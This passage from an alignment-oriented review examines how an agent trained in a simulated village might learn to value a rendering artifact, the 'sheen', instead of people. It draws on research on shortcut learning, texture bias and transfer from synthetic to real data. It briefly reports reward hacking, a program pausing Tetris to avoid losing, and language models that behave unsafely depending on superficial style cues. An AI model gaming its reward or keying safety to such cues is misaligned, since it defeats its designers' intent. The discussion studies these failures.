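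Those were still pictures of neutral faces, with lighting roughly matched to the photographs, so they contained no cues from movement or contact. In *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism* (2025), the quality of facial animation affected how realistic viewers found virtual humans, and the experimenters found no sign that this effect depended on how realistic the characters looked. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Environmental context effects on affective and cognitive empathy in virtual reality*, participants rated the human likeness of characters made with Epic Games' MetaHuman software at about 62 on average, on a scale from 1 to 101.

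Images from generative AI can be harder to spot, though results depend heavily on which images the experimenters choose. The 1,664 participants in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) averaged 85 percent accuracy. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult cases and found 54 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers recognised synthetic faces as synthetic only about 20 percent of the time. The 87 viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) identified 79 percent of video clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those it had made from text.

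A network can pick up regularities that people miss, so poor human performance doesn't prove that the artifacts are gone. Xia and colleagues compared rendered rooms with real photographs using the internal features of two image-recognition networks. By one measure, the distance from the photographs was 0.772 for triangle scenes and 0.470 for blob scenes. Better rendering narrowed the gap but didn't close it, although some of the remaining distance must come from comparing different rooms.

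All these experiments compare simulated things with real ones, so they provide evidence only about whether real people lack some detail that simulated people have. They can't show whether that detail also distinguishes simulated villagers from simulated goats and wells. If the simulator runs on a game engine, its builders can often check this by reading the code that draws and moves the villagers.

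## Why learners rely on shortcuts

Suppose the village's builders read their code and find that the sheen appears on faces and nowhere else. The agent could learn the wrong cue, the sheen, but it could also learn the right one, since every shiny face belongs to someone who talks, makes plans and gets hurt. According to premise 2, its learning will favour the sheen. Researchers have a fair amount of theory about when learners favour the wrong cue, but most of it concerns networks that sort examples into classes, a much simpler task than growing up among neighbours.

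### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. A person would have gone by shape, but shape and position predicted the right answer equally well in the training pictures.

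"Shortcut" can also mean the cue that such a rule uses, if the cue works in training but fails in conditions where the intended feature would still work. The sheen fits this definition because the man in the hospital lacks it but still speaks, plans and feels pain.

Shortcuts differ from both noise and overfitting. Noise, such as the weather on the day the agent meets someone, doesn't predict the right answer even in training. An agent that overfitted by memorising the faces of its few dozen neighbours would fail with a stranger from the next valley, and its makers would notice before they released it. An agent that relied on the sheen would pass that check, because strangers from the next valley are shiny too.

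Geirhos and colleagues also count the results of a badly specified reward as shortcuts, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. For the village, it helps to distinguish a badly specified reward from a shortcut. If the smile detector in the reward function responds to the sheen, an agent that comes to value the sheen has correctly learned what the function rewards. The shortcut problem arises when the reward was always right in the village but the agent still generalised from it wrongly.

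*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly. The feature must carry some information about the right answer in training that the core feature lacks, and it must lose this extra information in deployment. The sheen could meet the first condition because the villagers' behaviour doesn't perfectly predict reward. A villager who is asleep or unconscious doesn't talk or plan, but he is still shiny, so the sheen could predict reward better than the features the makers care about.

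Robots trained in simulation often do worse in reality, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this can happen because they learn shortcuts that depend on details of the simulation. They also argue that animals take shortcuts. A colleague told them a story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

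### Predictivity and availability

How much a network relies on a cue depends partly on the cue's *predictivity*, meaning how reliably it indicates the right answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) adds *availability*, meaning how easily the network can extract the cue from its input. The sheen is highly available because a small patch of pixels is enough to detect it. Pain can be less available, since an agent may have to connect a groan, a limp and an abandoned errand to detect it.

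To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues made artificial data with two classes and two hidden quantities, a core cue and a shortcut. The sign of each quantity indicated the right class with a chosen probability. For the core cue this was always 90 percent, and for the shortcut it was 90 percent or less. They spread each quantity over 100 input numbers in its own random pattern, added the two patterns together, and multiplied the shortcut's pattern by some factor to make it more available. After training networks on 3,200 examples, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier. (Some reliance is sensible, because the shortcut does carry information.)

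When the two cues were equally reliable, the networks preferred the more available one. They could prefer it even when it was less reliable, if its advantage in availability was large enough. For example, they could prefer a cue that was right 85 percent of the time if it was 64 times as strong as the other. Deeper networks had more of this bias. Linear models had little, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

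The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. The more reliably the background predicted the type of bird, the worse the networks did on birds shown against the wrong background, and their accuracy fell far more steeply than an ideal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on these birds.

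Hermann and colleagues derived how a cue's strength and predictivity trade off in a simplified network with one nonlinear hidden layer. Let a be the cue's strength in the input, and let μ be how far each class's average lies from zero on that cue, a distance that grows with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has a μ of about 1.04. So the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue if that cue is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation depends on several approximations, and the formula gives only the direction of the bias, which may be slight.

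It would be useful to work out how available each of the simulator's artifacts is to the agent, but nobody can do this yet. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and that researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. Availability and predictivity also aren't fully separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right answer.

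### Simplicity bias

The tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules is called *simplicity bias*. Several researchers have used it to explain why large networks do well on new data even though they could have memorised their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. They measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue. The boundary needs one piece if one class always has high values and the other low values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

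Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple, single-cut cue and many banded ones. Each cue alone predicted the class perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples and checked whether the network's answers changed. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the banded cues at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. When the experimenters removed the simple cue, the networks learned the banded ones.

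In another dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The networks relied on the simple cue even when a banded cue would have made them more accurate. In one test, the simple cue alone could give 95 percent accuracy, and any one of the banded cues could give 100 percent. The networks used the simple cue and got about 95 percent of new examples right.

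If the village works like this, the sheen corresponds to the digit, and everything that makes a villager a person corresponds to the truck. But Shah and colleagues built these datasets to bring out the bias, and the result may depend on how the bias is measured. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs, treats the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features, and reports finding networks that do attend to the photographs. However, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias in more natural images. Its networks learned from a few coarse, slowly varying components, even though the many fine ones were more predictive.

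### Gradient starvation

A cue that a network learns quickly can remove the errors the network needs to learn other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*, after showing that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Networks that sort things into classes usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. If that probability is p, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose an untrained network has to decide whether a figure is a villager. It starts at p = 0.5, so 1 − p is also 0.5. The weight on the sheen grows fastest because the sheen is the stronger signal, and soon the sheen alone has raised p to 0.98. Now 1 − p is only 0.02, so each example changes the weights a twenty-fifth as much. The weight on speech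 and planning has barely grown, and now it almost stops growing, even though speech and planning still predict the answer just as well.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a two-class problem when two features differ in strength and the training examples tie them together. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. In a demonstration, an ordinary network with 500 hidden units at first used both cues in the data. The data were then shifted slightly so that one cue alone could separate the classes by a thin margin, and a network trained on the shifted data ignored the other cue. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting helped.

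The village agent's value function doesn't learn by cross-entropy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the learning rule given earlier changes an estimate in proportion to the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it got. Once the sheen predicts the reward, there is no gap, so the agent learns nothing more about the other cues.

Animals sometimes do the same. If an animal already knows that a flash of light signals food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, it may not learn that the tone also signals food. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and Geirhos and colleagues describe it as related to what networks do. Blocking requires the animal to learn one cue first. In the village, the sheen and the villagers' minds are both present from the start, but a young agent can see a shiny face long before it can follow anyone's plans, so it may still learn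 the sheen first.

### The village in numbers

In the earlier toy calculation, the sheen was three times as strong as everything that villagers share with real people, so the learner valued the man in the hospital a tenth as much as a villager. We can use the same calculation to see what happens when a few villagers lack the sheen.

Suppose each villager has a mind-like behaviour cue of size 1 and a sheen of size 3, while wells and pots have neither. The agent estimates the value of helping a villager as w_m + 3w_s, where w_m is the weight on behaviour and w_s is the weight on sheen. The correct value is 1. For wells and pots, the estimate is 0 whatever the weights are, so the agent learns nothing from them.

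Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by η times the error times the size of its cue, where η sets the speed of learning. If the weights start at 0, it again stops at w_m = 0.1 and w_s = 0.3.

A mannequin with the villagers' skin shader and no mind scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, while the real man scores 0.1, so the agent would rescue the mannequin from a fire before the man. A weight of 1 on having a mind and 0 on the shader would have fitted the village equally well and valued the real man fully. Gradient descent didn't find those weights because it started from zero and went to the exact fit nearest that starting point.

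Now let 2 percent of villagers lack the sheen. An exact fit for them requires w_m = 1, and an exact fit for everyone else then requires w_s = 0. Only the right answer fits, so the agent will get there if it learns for long enough. The average squared error over all villagers is

0.98(w_m + 3w_s − 1)² + 0.02(w_m − 1)²

The speed of learning depends on the average products of the cues, which form a matrix with rows (1, 2.94) and (2.94, 8.82). Here 2.94 is 0.98 × 3, and 8.82 is 0.98 × 9. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the speed of learning along two perpendicular directions. They solve

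λ² − 9.82λ + 0.1764 = 0

and come to about 9.802 and 0.018. The slow direction therefore converges about 545 times more slowly than the fast one. Learning along the fast direction raises both weights together until shiny villagers get the right value. Learning along the slow one moves value from the sheen to behaviour, and only the rare villagers without a sheen provide any reason to do that.

With η at 0.1 and each step averaging over the whole population, the agent values shiny villagers at 1.00 after two steps, but values anyone without the sheen at 0.10. That lower value takes about 330 steps to reach 0.5 and about 1,220 to reach 0.9. The average squared error drops from 1 to 0.016 almost at once, so makers who watched only the error would think the agent had nearly finished learning. A long childhood might still be enough to correct this. More exceptions would also help. If 10 percent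 of villagers lacked the sheen, the ratio would fall from 545 to about 100.

The linear model is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats everything mind-like as a single cue. If speech, plans, pain and so on were ten separate cues of size 1, each would get a weight of 1/19, and the man would be worth 10/19, or about 0.53, even with no exceptions in the village. Engineers also routinely rescale a network's inputs, which could remove the sheen's advantage in size.

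The linear example is too optimistic in other respects. The linear learner is given "mind-like behaviour" as a ready-made number, whereas a real network has to learn to detect it from pixels and sounds, while training is already increasing the network's reliance on the sheen. A nonlinear network can also memorise the few villagers without a sheen as special cases and leave its rule for everyone else unchanged.

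Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, but this doesn't contradict the example. In their data each cue was sometimes wrong, so there was one best way to weigh the cues, and a linear model could come close to it. When every villager has the sheen, many weightings are equally good, and which one a model learns depends on where learning starts. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but the proof covers only whether rescaling a cue changes the pattern of a network's answers, not how the network divides credit between cues that always occur together.

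### If the agent understands people anyway

Cannell's point about realism implies that the agent needs a good model of what villagers want to get by, and the sheen doesn't help with that. Even if the sheen explains every reward, the agent still makes errors when it predicts villagers' behaviour, and it can learn about minds from those errors. On this view, a rich enough world model will contain the real feature regardless of the reward.

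Experiments on bird photographs suggest that a network can rely on a shortcut even when it has also learned the feature it was meant to use. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its matching background. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background, and on the worst one it was right only 38.4 percent of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network was right about 94 percent of the time, nearly as good as one trained on grey backgrounds from the start. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had more influence on its answers.

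In such a network, the layers before the last turn a picture into a set of features, and the last layer, the *readout*, weighs those features to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the readout with one trained on a small set of pictures in which background no longer predicted the bird, and left the rest of the network unchanged. On the usual version of Waterbirds, where 95 percent of backgrounds match, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and hardly any of the blonds were men, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and sex rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. Gains on two sets of texts were smaller.

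The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top always matched the class in training, the networks got every example wrong in the worst-performing mismatched group. A new readout could still recover the lower picture with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the top digit matched 99 percent of the time, a new readout could recover all three kinds of picture. This is more encouraging than the linear example, because a mismatch in one example out of a hundred was enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

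In a brain-like agent, the world model supplies the features and the value function acts as the readout, so the agent described earlier could know that the man is in pain and not care. A rich world model does make the agent more likely to value people rather than the sheen. Once the agent has a concept of someone with wishes and feelings, and uses it all day, that concept is far more available to the value function than the raw sights and sounds behind it. But retraining the readout would require experience of people without the sheen, or the sheen without people, and the village may not provide any.

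More of the same experience might not help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as describing its data in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the extra bits needed for each example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a rule about the sheen takes 100 bits to state and a rule about minds takes 10,000, but the sheen rule needs 0.1 more bits per encounter. The rule about minds gives the shorter description after 99,000 encounters. If every villager has the sheen and it predicts reward as well as minds do, the sheen rule always gives the shorter description. If the sheen predicts reward slightly better, as with the sleeping villager, further experience only increases the sheen rule's advantage.

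Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. As the amount of data grew, networks changed which feature they used, much as the theory predicted. The theory also allows a learner to move from a simple shortcut to the robust feature and then, with still more data, to abandon the robust feature for a complicated cue that predicts better only in the training environments.

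### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Most of these networks were small, but larger models with more varied training also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identifies 124 misleading patterns in real-world questions about images and tests 15 large vision-language models on them. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on the patterns. Extra training on synthetic examples made models better at resisting patterns they hadn't seen before, but worse overall.

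IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning. In one, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to behave safely or unsafely according to superficial cues such as style. This experiment is closer to the village than the bird photographs are, because the shortcut affected what the models did. Some of the other experiments, such as one that rewarded summaries for overlapping words, are evidence about faulty rewards instead.

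The closest parallel to a rendering artifact comes from photographs. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the barely visible traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. These traces correlate with what a picture shows because, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. To test whether networks exploit this correlation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's photographs with 22 different settings. They assigned one setting to each class of object and varied how often a photograph got its class's setting instead of a random one.

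Weak correlations did no noticeable harm, but as the correlation grew, the networks became more accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way and less accurate on the originals. Stojnić and colleagues then trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from the web, chosen so that camera settings were tied to subject matter more closely in some sets than in others. Camera traces interfered most with the networks trained on the set with the closest ties. The association between settings and subject in that set was only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas it would be 1 for a skin shader that the simulator applies to every villager and nothing else.

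## What networks use to recognise people and objects

A skin shader changes only the surface of a face, so it matters how much a learner relies on surfaces. In the late 2010s, many researchers came to believe that image networks relied on them heavily, largely because of experiments with images such as a cat's shape filled in with elephant skin. Later work disputes much of that view. More direct evidence comes from networks that learned about people mostly from computer graphics and were then tested on photographs of real people.

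### A cat in elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network recognises a cat by its shape or its fur. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over a picture and were then the standard design for image recognition.) The researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the contours of one picture and replaces its surface patterns with those of another. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant hide to make a picture of a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. Whether the network labels this picture "cat" or "elephant" shows whether it is relying on shape or texture.

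They made 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images from 16 everyday categories, including bears, boats and bottles. They used only source pictures that four standard networks, all trained on ImageNet, had classified correctly. Human volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The usual score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Humans scored 95.9 percent. ResNet-50, a larger version of the network in the circle-and-square experiment, scored 22.1 percent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent.

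One possible reason is that networks hardly need shape to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches nine pixels across, which are too small to show an object's outline. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

They then built a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the answer. The nine-pixel network scored only 10 percent on it. A ResNet-50 trained on these repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, so the same design could learn to use either texture or shape.

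The network trained on repainted pictures also did fairly well on ordinary ones. Without further training, its five best guesses included the right answer for 82.6 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for a network trained on them. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4 percent on repainted ones. The village agent would face this harder change, from a world where a surface detail is informative to one where it is missing.

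### Why networks came to prefer texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether shape is simply harder for networks to learn in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. One of their tests used Navon figures, which are large letters made of copies of a smaller letter, such as an H made of small S's. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. Both network designs they tried learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet, the older design, learned the large letter with less data and less training.

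Much of the texture bias came from the routine practice of training networks on random crops of each photograph, enlarged to full size. A crop can be as small as 8 percent of the picture, so it may show a cat's fur but not its shape. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

They also kept the random crops but made each one cover at least 64 percent of the picture. They added colour shifts, blur and noise, each to half of the pictures. These changes raised the shape bias to 48.7 percent. Altering three-quarters of the pictures and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 percent.

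The shape-bias score leaves out images where the network picked neither the shape nor the texture, so it can make the network's choices look more decisive than they were. The ResNet-50 that scored 19.5 percent picked the shape for 11.7 percent of the images, the texture for 48.4 percent, and neither for the remaining 40 percent. Its score is 11.7 divided by the sum of 11.7 and 48.4.

ImageNet's labels may also encourage texture bias, because many of them are dog breeds with similar outlines and different coats. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks also went by texture most of the time when they had learned mostly without labels, for example by working out how far somebody had rotated a picture.

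The later layers of the networks contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result with birds and backgrounds.

### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test has problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "texture" in these images also carries colour and small pieces of shape. For example, an airplane painted with a clock texture has bits of clock all over it. Style transfer also covers the background, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

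Two other papers support parts of this criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the contours of the second object are visible inside the supposed texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. The networks hadn't changed, so the score must partly measure how much texture the picture contains.

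Burgert and colleagues therefore took ordinary pictures and weakened one cue at a time. To break up an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares. They used a six-by-six grid to break up the object's parts as well. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail while mostly preserving the edges. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept, with results from 20 human volunteers for comparison.

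| | Overall shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts, and have no inherent bias towards texture. The claim about local shape may be too strong. By their own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about half of a picture's texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. A network that relied equally on both would therefore probably do worse on the shuffled pictures. They also chose most of the test pictures because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, and such pictures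 may contain more cues than a network needs to recognise them.

The evidence against an inherent bias is better. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy when the parts were disrupted. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, came close to the human results throughout. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that networks trained with help from language relied much less on texture in cue-conflict images than standard ones did. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision leads networks to rely on shape, which is encouraging for an agent meant to have a childhood.

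The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on satellite pictures, it relied heavily on texture, perhaps because texture distinguishes a field from a housing estate. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

So a narrower version of the texture bias claim holds. Networks trained on ImageNet in the traditional way rely a lot on small details, and usually classify images by those details when they conflict with the overall shape. This bias comes largely from the training pictures and how engineers prepare them, and different training can remove much of it.

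Real elephants have wrinkled hide, so a network that relies on it will do well at the zoo, but the sheen in the village causes trouble because real people don't have it. If the agent recognises people by the local shape of their eyes and mouths, it will be using features that the man in the hospital also has. But the sheen is a small detail too, and it predicts people perfectly in the village, so a learner that adapts to its data is likely to use it.

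### Trained on renderings, tested on photographs

Engineers have wanted to train networks on rendered people for years, because a renderer has the exact position of every body part and nobody has to label the images by hand. *Learning from Synthetic Humans* (2017) used large numbers of rendered people to train networks to identify body parts and estimate depth. *BEDLAM* (Black, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes such early figures as naked bodies with crude textures pasted on, set against random backgrounds. Networks trained on them still needed further training on real images.

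Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, trained networks on 100,000 rendered faces and no real images. One network did *face parsing*, which means labelling each pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on. Another located 68 landmarks, such as points along the jaw and around the eyes. The researchers tested both on collections of real photographs and compared them with the same kinds of network trained on real photographs from each collection.

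Black and colleagues trained networks to estimate a person's pose and body shape in three dimensions from a single image. They used about 750,000 cropped pictures of people from BEDLAM, their own rendered dataset, and 85,000 from AGORA, an older rendered dataset. They also trained the same method on real images.

| Source | Test on real photographs | Trained on renderings | Trained on real images |
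|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Face parsing, Helen (score) | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Wood and colleagues | Face parsing, LaPa (score) | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Wood and colleagues | Landmarks, 300W common (error) | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Wood and colleagues | Landmarks, 300W challenging (error) | 4.86 | 5.77 |
| Black and colleagues | Joint positions, 3DPW (error in mm) | 72.0 | 73.9 |
| Black and colleagues | Joint positions, RICH (error in mm) | 84.5 | 90.0 |
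| Black and colleagues | Body shape, SSP-3D (error in mm) | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Black and colleagues | Body shape, HBW (error in mm) | 22 | 27 |

Higher scores and lower errors are better, so the networks trained on renderings did better in seven of the eight comparisons. In the face comparisons, the networks trained on real photographs even had an advantage, because their training photographs came from the same collection as the test.

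However, the face networks had some help from real labels. Human annotators and the renderer mark the outline of a nose or jaw slightly differently, so Wood and colleagues trained a second network to convert the first one's answers to the annotators' conventions. Without this second network, the landmark error on the common photographs was 5.61, compared with 3.44 for the network trained on real photographs. The second network never saw an image, so it couldn't have found a mouth that the first one had missed. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from labelling conventions.

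The caveat for BEDLAM is more serious because the layers that extract features from the image had already trained on COCO, a large collection of real photographs, to locate people's joints. In one set of experiments, the average joint error on 3DPW was 73.0 millimetres with this pretraining, 82.1 with pretraining on ImageNet instead, and 97.8 with none. Black and colleagues suggest that real photographs expose the network to variety that the renderings lack.

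An agent that had spent its whole life in the village would be more like the network that started from scratch. But that network also worked reasonably well on real people, with an error close to the 96.9 millimetres of SPIN, an earlier method that had learned from real images.

### If a detail marks the person

These successes are less relevant to the sheen than they seem, because every crop in the body-pose tests contains a person. A network gains nothing there from a detail that only distinguishes people from other things, and the sheen wouldn't help it locate an elbow. A network could therefore learn to locate elbows very well from rendered people, and we still wouldn't know whether it would have used the sheen to decide what counts as a person.

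Face parsing is a better test because the network has to distinguish skin from hair, clothes and background. Wood and colleagues used the same kind of shader for all their skin, so any quirk it had would have identified skin in every training picture. Yet their network scored 95.1 for skin on the real photographs in Helen, the same as the network trained on real photographs, and 97.1 on LaPa, compared with 97.5. This is good evidence that training with a skin shader needn't stop a network from recognising real skin. But the shader was designed to look realistic, so its quirks may have been too faint to be worth learning, unlike the village's sheen.

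Detecting pedestrians is even closer to what the agent must do, because the detector has to pick them out from everything else in the street. *MOTSynth* (2021) reports that detectors and tracking methods trained only on synthetic street scenes worked well on real ones, and concludes that synthetic data could completely replace real data for these tasks. If those detectors had relied mainly on a detail that real pedestrians lacked, they would have missed the real pedestrians.

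The people in BEDLAM also had some obvious artifacts. They were all barefoot, and their faces didn't move. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the skin didn't reflect light realistically and that the hair looked wrong under some lights. A network can evidently learn to analyse real bodies from simulated people with these faults, at least if it also learns from COCO.

Not all synthetic images of people train networks so well. In *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), a network trained only on synthetic images scored 0.449 for locating people's joints in real photographs, while one trained on real images scored 0.746. With filtered synthetic images, the score was slightly lower, at 0.430. Adding the unfiltered synthetic images to the real ones raised the score to 0.761. Each figure comes from a single training run, so that small improvement may be luck, but the gap of about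 0.30 between synthetic and real training images is too large to dismiss as luck.

Some researchers blame the look of the renderings. *PoseDreamer* (2026) describes a "synthetic look" in rendered people that makes networks trained on them less useful in the real world. The paper proposes generated images as an alternative, which is some reason to stress the problem. But *Synthetic-Child* (2026) reports the same problem with its own rendered children, and uses an image generator to make them look more real. Such generators learn from photographs of real people, so the added realism comes from outside the simulator. An agent raised in a simulated village that used this method would no longer be learning from simulation alone.

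### How much variety the renderings needed

The successful datasets took a lot of deliberate work. Wood and colleagues built their face model from scans of 511 people, then added 200 sets of skin textures, about 27,000 expressions, 512 hairstyles, 142 beards and 448 lighting environments. They also added clothes, hats, masks and glasses, and varied the camera position. Because they chose these features independently, some combinations were unusual, such as feminine faces with beards. Such combinations would look odd in a village, but they keep a learner from relying on a beard to predict the rest of a face.

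Wood and colleagues also altered the finished images during training by rotating, warping and blurring them, changing their brightness and adding noise. They explain that rendered images would otherwise have no imperfections. Without these changes, the landmark error on challenging photographs rose from 4.86 to 7.87, well above the 5.77 of the network trained on real photographs. Leaving out hair and clothing raised the error only to 5.37.

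BEDLAM combines 271 body shapes, 100 skin textures, 27 hairstyles, 111 outfits and 2,311 recorded movements. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. A network trained on 38,000 crops from BEDLAM had an average joint error of 80.8 millimetres on 3DPW, compared with 88.0 for one trained on 85,000 crops from the less varied AGORA. Better clothing may explain some of the difference, because Black and colleagues also found that realistically simulated clothes worked significantly better than clothes painted onto bodies.

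*BEDLAM2.0* (Tesch, Becherini and colleagues, 2025) doubled BEDLAM's number of body movements to 4,643 and increased the number of outfits to 187. It also added shoes, many more heavy bodies, and more realistic hair for every figure. Much of the work went into the cameras, which have a wider range of lenses and follow movements recorded from real phones and headsets. Networks trained on the new data were more accurate than those trained on the original BEDLAM by every standard measure.

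Training on a narrower dataset can sometimes transfer too. *Avatar4D* (2025) trained networks on synthetic baseball players and tested them on real soccer players, and did the same with ice hockey and lacrosse. It reports strong results on the unfamiliar sports, but the players still had human bodies and movements, so the change from training to testing was only moderate.

The village's few dozen neighbours offer very little variety by comparison. The makers could add thousands of visitors with different hair and clothes, but the visitors might all have the same sheen. Wood and colleagues didn't vary everything either, since every face had the same arrangement of triangles and the same kind of skin material. Perhaps enough variety in other respects taught the network to rely on features that real faces share, or the fixed details may have been realistic enough not to matter. The experiments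 can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody gave the faces an obvious false marker and measured how much variety it took for the network to ignore it.

### What the networks had that the agent may lack

These networks also received much more detailed feedback than the village agent would get. For every rendered face, the landmark network received 68 pairs of coordinates, or 136 numbers, to compare with its answer. If it had relied on the sheen instead of the mouth, it would have misplaced the corners of the mouth, and training would have corrected it. The agent might receive one number when a villager smiles, and no correction if it attributes that number to the sheen. It could still learn to recognise people without labels, by predicting what villagers will do, but that needn't correct what it values.

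The engineers also had real photographs to test on. Black and colleagues compared different starting points and amounts of training data by their errors on 3DPW. Wood and colleagues used real faces to measure the effect of hair, clothing and altered images. When renderings leave out something important, tests like these show that something is wrong, and the engineers can try again. Published results therefore show what a network can learn from rendered people after much adjustment, but not how it would do if its makers built one simulator, trained it once and made no corrections.

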